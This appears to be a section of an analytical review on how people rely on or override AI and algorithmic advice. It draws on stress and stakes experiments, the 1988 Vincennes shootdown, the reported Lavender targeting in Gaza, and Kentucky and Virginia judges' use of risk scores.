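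It is uncertain how readily people can shift blame to an AI. Stachowicz and Idzikowska cite work by Aschauer and colleagues (2023) suggesting that managers may be more inclined to share responsibility with a human adviser than with an algorithm. In the die-roll experiment by Leib and colleagues, however, people assigned almost identical shares of responsibility to AI and human advisers. Only a few pence were involved, and participants did not have to answer to an employer or court. People with a career at stake may care much more about whether an adviser can share the blame.

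### Fear of being replaced

An operator who thinks an AI may take her job has a reason to hope it performs badly. That hope is about the system rather than any particular answer, and it could lead her to search every output for faults. It resembles the attitudes in Hemesath and Tepe's experiments, where people misread tables of results in ways that favored their existing views on AI.

The same fear could make her more compliant. If managers count how often each employee overrides the system, overriding it often may look like resistance, and a worried employee may approve doubtful outputs to seem cooperative. The employees with the most to lose are often the most experienced, so some of their objections will be correct. Experts may also reject outputs without fearing for their jobs. The security professionals who underused an algorithm in Logg and colleagues' research may have been confident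 in their own skill.

Researchers can't tell which of these effects is stronger just by counting rejections. They could tell half of a group of operators that the company will use a trial to decide whether to cut staff, and tell the rest that it will use the trial to improve the software. Everyone would then review the same outputs, some of which contain planted errors. If fear only makes people more careful, the first group should reject more of the wrong outputs but no more of the right ones. If fear makes them want the system to fail, they should reject more of the right ones too. If it makes them compliant, they should accept more of the wrong ones.

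## Do stress, time pressure and high stakes change how people use AI advice?

Researchers use the word "stress" for fear, a racing heart, a short deadline, too many tasks and responsibility for other people's lives, although these could affect reliance on AI advice in different ways. An operator can experience them all at once, as did the crew of the American warship that shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988.

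| Kind of stress | Why reliance might rise | Why reliance might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily arousal, such as a rise in the hormone cortisol | Careful thought becomes harder, so operators check less | Operators become more alert to danger, including bad advice |
| Shortage of time | Accepting an output is quicker than checking it | Operators have no time to consider the output and keep their first answer |
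| Workload, the number of tasks competing for attention | Leaving one task to the AI frees attention for the others | The output is one more thing to read |
| Stakes, the size of the consequences | Operators doubt themselves or want to share the blame | A missed error costs more, so checking is worth more |

If people weigh up whether to check AI advice, time pressure should make them check less and high stakes should make them check more. Suppose an AI gets 2 percent of drug doses wrong, a wrong dose does 100 units of harm, and a nurse can always spot a mistake by spending a minute on it. Each check prevents 2 units of harm on average, so she should check if the delay does less harm than that. On a quiet night the delay might do 1 unit of harm, but with patients waiting it might do 5, so she should accept the dose without checking. If a wrong dose would do 1,000 units of harm, each check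 prevents 20 units on average, so she should check even on a busy night. But if she can't tell a right dose from a wrong one, checking prevents no harm, however high the stakes are.

### Stress in the body

Rice and Keller had found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, but either stress or a simple lack of time could have caused this. To study stress separately, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023, *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*) recruited 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all on active military duty. Half took the Trier Social Stress Test, which usually involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of judges. The others did a harmless version. Afterwards, cortisol was 0.8 to 1 standard deviations higher in the stressed group, and only that group became more anxious.

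Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence 100 times. After each first guess, they received advice from one of two AI partners and could change their answer. One partner was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, although the researchers had told participants that both were about 90 percent reliable. Stress had no significant effect on reliance overall, although McGuire and Bernkopf had expected stress to increase it. Both groups relied more on the more accurate partner.

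Among the 63 men, stress reduced reliance on the better partner, but only in those who did not know that correct answers earned money (d = 0.81). That comparison involved about 31 men. The experiment included only 17 women, too few to test whether men and women differ.

In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) used a milder method. They asked 36 people to read about a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. Participants then made 15 choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, and an AI adviser recommended an option after each choice.

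People in the high-stress group trusted the AI adviser less than those in the low-stress group (3.7 compared with 4.7 out of 7, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations), but stress had no significant effect on how often they accepted its advice. When choosing supplies for a group, highly stressed participants switched to the AI's choice 55 percent of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 30 percent in the low-stress group, though this difference could be due to chance. Six of the twelve participants said they gave the AI more weight in these choices because they thought it knew better than they did what other people would need.

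The experiment had only twelve people in each group, so it could reliably detect only very large effects. Its null result for behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect. The choices also had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower trust was an improvement.

Yang and colleagues cite two earlier papers as evidence that stress makes people trust and rely on intelligent systems less. One is a 2020 conference paper by Litaker and Mayhorn on stress and decision support. The other is a 2017 paper by Satterfield and colleagues on risk, which they varied by changing how much money participants could lose.

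### Higher stakes

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment on risk. Thirty people each received $50 and defended a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation, alongside an autonomous teammate that guarded its own area. A low score would cost participants $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Those who could lose $40 intervened more often in the teammate's area.

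Shaw interprets the interventions as a sign of lower trust. Because participants with $40 at stake did not score significantly higher than the others, Shaw warns that people may under-rely on automation when the stakes are high. But some of the interventions may have been sensible, since more enemies got past the automated teammate than past the participants, and fewer got through overall when $40 was at stake. Satterfield's dissertation on the same question, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, reports mixed evidence that trust falls as risk rises.

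Haduong and Smith (2024) concluded in *Raising the Stakes* that pressure to perform makes people use AI advice more appropriately. In their first experiment, 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict and judged again. The researchers chose reviews so that about half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Forty workers received fixed pay, while the other 45 lost $0.80 of a $2 bonus for each mistake on high-stakes reviews and $0.10 of a $1 bonus for each mistake on low-stakes ones.

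On high-stakes reviews, workers who could lose money were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's verdict when it was right (p = 0.008). They were no better at resisting the AI's verdict when it was wrong (p = 0.995), and on low-stakes reviews they were worse at resisting wrong verdicts. The significant effects were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. An effect that small should not be significant with 85 people, so the analysis probably treated several judgements by the same person as independent.

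The workers who could lose money also changed more of their answers overall (16.3 percent compared with 11.6 percent), and people who switch more often will make more correct switches even if they can't tell good advice from bad. Accuracy was 48 percent with fixed pay and 49 percent with the bonus, about the same as guessing. A second experiment with 76 workers added highlights of the words that influenced the AI's verdict, and the benefit of high stakes was no longer significant.

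*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), a separate study with the same short title, found that higher stakes made people's reliance on AI less appropriate. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 percent.

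Johnson predicted that higher stakes would reduce over-reliance. The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis (d = 0.44) but agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers (r = 0.27). When the AI contradicted a participant's correct initial answer, the median participant kept that answer 33 percent of the time with high stakes and 42 percent with low stakes (p = 0.054). Both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the high-stakes group may not have felt much more pressure.

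Both studies resemble the case of the nurse who can't recognise a wrong dose. The workers could not tell genuine reviews from fake ones, and Johnson suggests that the images left people too unsure of their own diagnoses to defend them. High stakes give such people a reason to try harder, but the extra effort doesn't help them find the AI's errors. They may defer to the AI because they have no better way to settle their doubts.

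High stakes seem to have the opposite effect when people choose who should make a decision. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offered one of six services. The students chose either an algorithm or human experts to carry out the service, and earned €4 if it succeeded. For every service, the algorithm had a 70 percent chance of success and the experts had a 60 percent chance.

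Filiz and colleagues found that 50.7 percent of people chose the algorithm in serious scenarios (driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases), compared with 70.8 percent in trivial ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts; p = 0.014). They had expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so choose the algorithm more often.

Because the students knew the odds, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy should not have influenced them. However, the real stakes were the same in every scenario, since choosing the experts always cost 40 cents on average. The students may have objected on principle to software assessing criminal cases, however serious a mistake would be. They also chose a decision-maker without seeing any output, as did the Americans surveyed about the Federal Reserve.

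### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

An AI can also make the same mistake as an expert, which makes the mistake look correct. In Rosenbacke's study of ear infections, physicians almost never changed a wrong decision after an AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested whether this false confirmation also affects pathologists and whether time pressure makes it worse.

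The study's 28 participants all worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which pathologists do routinely. An estimate that is too high can lead doctors to trust a genetic test that has missed a mutation. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, assessed the same images with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown, and these images blurred when three quarters of the time had passed.

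The researchers compared two groups of cases in which the expert's first estimate was wrong. In the first group, the AI's figure was within 15 points of that estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the second, the AI's figure was further away. The expert's final estimate was still wrong in both groups.

| | The AI shared the expert's error (78 cases) | The AI's figure was further away (139 cases) |
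|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it shared their error, and they were more confident in their wrong answers. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But an expert with good reason to trust her own judgment, like the bank's document examiner, should give less weight to a figure far from her own. The weights in the first column are also imprecise, because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a third is based on. Even if the experts reasoned well, the AI's agreement did not alert them to their error.

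The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the bias and concluded that it weakened it. Their measure cannot support either conclusion. It shows how the distance between the final estimate and the AI's figure depends on the distance between the first estimate and the AI's figure. For an expert who gives all advice the same weight, the relationship is:

final distance from the AI = (1 − weight on the AI) × first distance from the AI

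Suppose a pathologist always moves her estimate 40 percent of the way towards the AI's. If she starts 10 points away, she ends 6 points away, and if she starts 30 points away, she ends 18 points away. She ends closer to the AI's estimate when it was close to hers at the start, but she isn't biased towards advice that agrees with her.

Rosbach and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also calculated the weights in the table. However, they separated images with and without the countdown only for the first measure, not for these weights. The first measure fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with the countdown. An expert who gave all advice the same weight would produce this change by raising that weight from 0.35 to 0.44. The fall could therefore reflect a general rise in reliance, and it does not show whether time pressure changed how the experts responded to advice that agreed with them.

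### Was the extra reliance harmful?

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, confirmed that reliance rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a variant of the weight of advice (p = 0.017). Having the AI reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2 with the countdown, and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it.

However, the AI led some experts to abandon correct judgements. One kind of genetic sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted how often experts moved from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side when the AI was wrong too. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent. In another 29, a correct AI prediction helped an expert move from the wrong side to the right one. Some experts might have changed sides without the AI,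 since they were judging the images again after two weeks.

Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), which the researchers see as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so much that, with 19 cases in each group, chance could easily produce this gap.

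Rosbach and colleagues also point out that in a real laboratory the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, whereas their participants had a countdown for each image. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of short time limits than about those of workload.

### Why less time can also reduce reliance

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on AI, though one of the studies it cites, by Haduong and Smith, varied pay and set no time limit. The paper assumes that time pressure has this effect in order to test a new measure of reliance. It gave programmers either one hour or four hours to build a web application. If the measure works, it should give higher scores in the one-hour group.

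The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased reliance, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which it reduced reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation.

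Whether people see the AI's answer before or after deciding may explain part of this disagreement. If an operator has to decide before she sees the AI's answer, keeping her decision is the quickest option, so a short deadline favours her own judgement. If the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, as it was in the second round of the pathology experiment, adopting it is quicker than working out her own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes another experiment, in which people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and were about as accurate as with other arrangements. No experiment here varied both the order and the deadline to test whether the deadline's effect on reliance reverses when the order changes.

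The studies also gave participants no reason to hope for a particular answer, so they do not show how stress affects selective adherence. Time pressure could make a biased operator look less biased. Suppose half of the outputs she receives are welcome, and she normally checks 80 percent of the unwelcome ones and 20 percent of the welcome ones. When she is in a hurry, she checks only 20 percent of the unwelcome ones and 10 percent of the welcome ones. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10, but she checks 15 percent of all outputs instead of 50 percent, so she will miss many more errors.

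## What happened when people in combat relied on machine outputs?

Researchers cannot put volunteers under fire, so most evidence about operators in combat comes from inquiries and interviews after people have died. In 1988, an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655 although the ship's radar data were correct. After October 2023, Israeli officers reportedly approved targets from an AI system called Lavender that they knew was sometimes wrong. In both cases, the people involved had reason to be afraid or angry, but it is much harder to show that those feelings caused their actions.

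### The airliner that the crew thought was descending

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their position, speed and altitude. Aegis also recorded its data, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the crew's memories with what their consoles had displayed.

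Military and civilian aircraft answer a ship's automatic radio queries with different codes. The confusion began when one operator saw a code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, although the Airbus airliner sent only a civilian code. The code he saw could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his device pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. He announced a possible F-14, and most of the control room believed him. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

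When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a sailor who handled tracking information began reporting that it was descending, but according to the recordings, it was above 11,000 feet and climbing. The sailor repeated his warning whenever the channel was free and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking at his own console, which would have shown the climb. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

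Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and making that decision, and he spent much of it directing the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned sharply to aim the other, equipment fell in the control room.

The crew therefore misread or overlooked a correct output from Aegis, rather than accepting a wrong one, and relied on each other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, go further and say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official documents contradict this account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement.

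### Why did the crew report a descent?

The recordings are solid evidence of the airliner's altitude, but every explanation of the crew's mistake is an inference. US Department of Defense investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist after the hearings had ended. Drawing on their advice, the investigators wrote that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. They suggested that the sailor, once convinced he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack. That would be confirmation bias, but it would not be motivated reasoning unless he wanted an attack, and nothing in the inquiry suggests he did.

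The investigators also considered simpler mistakes. The sailor may have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for the altitude. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Some of them may have seen a correct figure and later misremembered when they saw it. In that case, their testimony makes the misreading before the launch look more widespread than it was.

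Alternatively, the crew may have confused two aircraft. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and the *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474. The ship then adopted the number 4131 from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, and the computers reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots.

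The inquiry's timeline lends this some support. A minute or two before the launch, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner's speed was about 385. The investigators ruled out a fault in which the data link attached the number 4131 to two aircraft, but a person could still have asked for the airliner by its old number.

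In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) compared the recordings with the crew's recollections. She concluded that the data supported the track-number explanation and that stress had mattered less than the inquiry had found. Her sources included interviews with Rogers, who favoured this explanation and had a stake in it. Stress could also have contributed to such a mix-up, since a calmer crew might have noticed that track 4474 was over 100 miles away.

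The way the control room was organised made either kind of mistake hard to catch. Its large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers depended on spoken reports. He had also reorganised the team for the Persian Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a second check.

According to a critical account from the U.S. Naval Institute, the captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, received nearly the same data and judged the aircraft harmless because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals. When he heard that Rogers intended to shoot, he assumed that Rogers, who had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard, knew something he didn't, and he did not object. Carlson was not fighting gunboats, which fits the stress explanation. But the aircraft was also not heading for his ship, and he had a different crew and a more cautious attitude to the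 Iranians. Any of these differences could explain his better judgement.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

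Combat stress was a convenient explanation because it made the error forgivable and put no blame on the machine. When the first findings leaked, Time reported that some people in Washington suspected an attempt to protect Aegis from criticism. The explanation may still be right, but the inquiry had no measurements of anyone's stress to support it.

In 2003, American missile crews made the opposite mistake and relied on machine outputs that were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system that killed three people. They attribute the accidents to an error in an automated aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Operators who follow such a practice may accept wrong outputs whatever they feel, so it is hard to tell whether emotion affected how people used Lavender.

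### Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation in the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. Democracy Now! put the number at up to 37,000. Abraham's sources, who were anonymous Israeli officers, said the army let officers adopt the system's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). One officer called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". The reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure the target was a man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeated the investigation's figure of a 10 percent error rate for the system.

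The officers also said that they had lost friends and colleagues in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that their superiors pressed them for more targets. One said that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier.

The Israeli military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. An article in *JUSTICE* likewise says that, as a basic principle of the Israeli military, only a commander can make the final decision to use force. This principle is compatible with what the officers said, because a commander can make a final decision in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, however, cite a later Washington Post investigation and write that the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

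Outsiders cannot settle this without logs of the reviews. If the officers' figures are right, though, the reviews could not have achieved much:

37,000 names × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours, or about five weeks' work for one officer

37,000 names × 10 minutes ≈ 6,200 hours, or about three years' work for one officer

37,000 names × 10 percent = 3,700 people wrongly marked

A check that the target was a man would have caught only the women among those 3,700. (The calculation assumes that officers reviewed every name, which they may not have done.)

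### Emotion, orders or quotas?

Emotion could have led the officers to approve targets too easily in two ways. An officer who wanted revenge would have welcomed each new target and had little reason to look for mistakes, while one who distrusted his own grief might have preferred the machine because it had none. The remark about coldness fits the second possibility better. It also recalls the die-roll experiment, in which people seemed to use an adviser's encouragement as permission. The Modern War Institute at West Point similarly warns that soldiers may shift accountability to an AI by telling themselves that it recommended or confirmed their choice. But one officer's remark is very little evidence for any of this.

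Orders explain the conduct with fewer assumptions than emotion does. If the army approved the lists in advance and required no thorough check, an officer with no feelings about 7 October would have had no more reason than any other to spend ten minutes checking a name. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers, not the operator's automation bias. Pressure for more targets would also discourage checking, since every minute of it delays the next target. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly argues that institutions that reward speed and volume, rather than AI software, narrow commanders' judgement.

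Judging by the officers' own account, orders and quotas best explain the short reviews. Anger may still have made commanders more willing to approve such rules, and emotion may have made officers less likely to object. The military's records could test this. If grief or anger shortened the reviews, officers who had lost someone should have spent less time on each target than colleagues under the same orders. If orders or quotas did, everyone's review times should have changed when the rules or the demand for targets changed.

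Even complete records might not reveal selective adherence. The lists contained people Lavender had marked, so an officer who wanted more targets would rarely have reviewed an unwelcome output, such as advice to leave someone alone.

Armies have since used AI to choose targets faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, the American system Maven gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. *Kill Chain*, a commentary on that war, discusses a school in Minab that an American intelligence database still listed as a military facility. The attack on it killed more than 150 people, most of them girls. Reports have linked the strike to AI-supported targeting, but the AI's exact role is uncertain. An outdated database could explain the error regardless of what the people who approved the strike felt, so the case is not yet evidence about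 emotion.

### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

Experiments can at least show how people treat military advice when nobody has told them to accept it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

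In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. The figures for AI advice come from the easier trials, in which they could see everything they needed to check it:

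| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which they switched to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Trials in which the AI was right and they did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. However, the percentages seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right had no reason to switch but would still count as rejecting correct advice, so the row is weak evidence of aversion.

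The result for wrong advice is more convincing. There were only two possible answers, so participants could switch to a wrong one only if their first answer had been right. The cadets did much better in practice, so their first answers were probably right more often, which would have given them more chances to make this mistake. They still made it less than half as often. They also changed more of their answers when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The young public responded almost the same way to both descriptions.

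Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people who choose a military academy may differ from their peers before any training starts. Knowing more about AI does not seem to be the reason. In a regression that included participants' background in AI, the cadets still made fewer errors, and that background had no significant effect of its own. (A simple regression could miss the curved pattern that Horowitz and Kahn found.)

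Neither experiment tried to make participants afraid or angry. The time limits were short, but participants were in no danger and had no reason to hope that an aircraft was hostile. The cadets were answering a survey, and a crew in the position of the *Vincennes* might do much worse than they did.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that armies use to choose targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from the AI rather than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) adds that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that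 the experiments showed no automation bias. The soldiers may reasonably have wanted more evidence before trusting an unfamiliar source.

These soldiers were free to reject the AI's recommendations, and they were warier of it than of human officers. If Lavender's reviewers approved targets in 20 seconds, the contrast is another reason to suspect that orders and quotas led them to do so. It is a weak reason, because people take more care when they know researchers are watching, and the soldiers knew that no one would die in the simulated strikes.

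The study also seems to have measured how vengeful participants felt towards the adversary. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the paper, noted from the paper's results tables that more vengeful participants approved more strikes. This is a second-hand report of a correlation, and vengeful soldiers might approve more strikes whoever recommends them. Testing whether vengefulness makes people accept an AI's outputs selectively would require an AI that sometimes advises against a strike.

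## Do judges, officials, police and managers override algorithms selectively?

Unlike Lavender's reviewers, judges in many American courts regularly see outputs they may want to reject. An algorithm recommends leniency for some defendants and not for others. The records cover thousands of real decisions and show when the judge departed from the recommendation, but not what the judge wanted.

Wanting a particular outcome is one of several possible reasons to override an algorithm. A judge may also have information the algorithm lacks, disagree with the policy behind its recommendation, be too busy to read the score, or decide cases as she always has. If she has useful private information, her overrides should make her decisions more accurate. If she disagrees with the policy, her overrides should follow a principle she would defend openly. If she is busy or acting from habit, her decisions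 should stay much as they were before the algorithm was introduced. If she wants a particular outcome, her overrides should lean towards the one that benefits her, so it helps to identify that outcome first.

### Kentucky judges and visible mistakes

In August 2018, a judge in Kentucky set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody will ever know whether he would have come to court if released, but if the judge had released him and he had committed a violent crime, the mistake would have been obvious. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, argues that this imbalance may push judges to be too harsh, and Kentucky's judges also have to win elections.

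Since 1976, the state has scored defendants on their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. By 2011, the score came from twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. Judges saw only whether the total was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score and recommended that they not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. About 90 percent of defendants were in those two groups, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of them without money bail.

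In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the law's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016 and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

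The gradual return to old practice looks like habit, but the law's first effects suggest that blame mattered too. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, noticed that the state had not changed how it calculated the scores when the law took effect. Judges had the same predictions before and after June 2011, and only the recommendation was new. If they used the algorithm purely as a source of information, the law should have made no difference. Instead, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 10 to 15 points, or about half. (This is a larger change than in the overall release rate, which also counts people who paid their bail.)

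Some judges had probably ignored the scores until the law required them to look, so part of the increase could come from information that was new to them. Albright (2025) estimated that judges had used the scores in about 80 percent of earlier cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

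A second check looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors at all. Judges could see that these people were low-risk without an algorithm, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The radiologist in the earlier example likewise accepts the AI's mark because of what could happen to her if she overrode it.

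Albright's results rule out the idea that judges only learned something new about risk, but they do not establish that judges were relieved of a fear. A judge who had no worries about re-election might also have followed the recommendation because she thought she should respect the legislature's stated wishes, and her record would look the same as that of a judge who had been relieved of such worries.

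### Did Kentucky's judges treat Black defendants differently?

The Intercept reported that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the magazine that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. That would be the kind of selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for in their experiments on decisions about dismissing teachers.

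Albright (2024) also found the gap, but traced most of it to differences between judges. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, the two groups received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it afterwards. When Albright's model allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

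For example, suppose a rural judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants and follows the recommendation for 60 percent of each group. A city judge sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants and follows it for 30 percent of each group. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but across both courts 48 percent of white defendants benefit from the recommendation, compared with 33 percent of Black defendants.

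Kentucky resembles this example. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, but in a handful, more than 30 percent are. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded to the recommendation by about 4 percentage points less. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political cover, which would again explain the pattern as self-protection. But those places also differ in other ways, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county was rural.

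About 2 points of the gap could reflect judges applying the same label differently. That is small enough to be chance, though it doesn't make the outcome fairer to a Black defendant who stayed in jail.

### Virginia judges and young offenders

Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges paid attention to the scores. Offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed the cutoff. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

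Judges often spared young offenders from incarceration even though the algorithm gave them high risk scores, because young people reoffend more often. Young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac think this leniency toward young offenders was mostly deliberate, because courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for what they do. It would count as a mistake if judges were assessed only on how well they predict crime. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), calls the deviations "suggestive of alternative objectives". The judges' interests support this reading, because a young offender who gets a short sentence is more likely than an older one to reoffend and embarrass the judge. Judges who cared mainly about protecting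 themselves would therefore have been harsher on the young.

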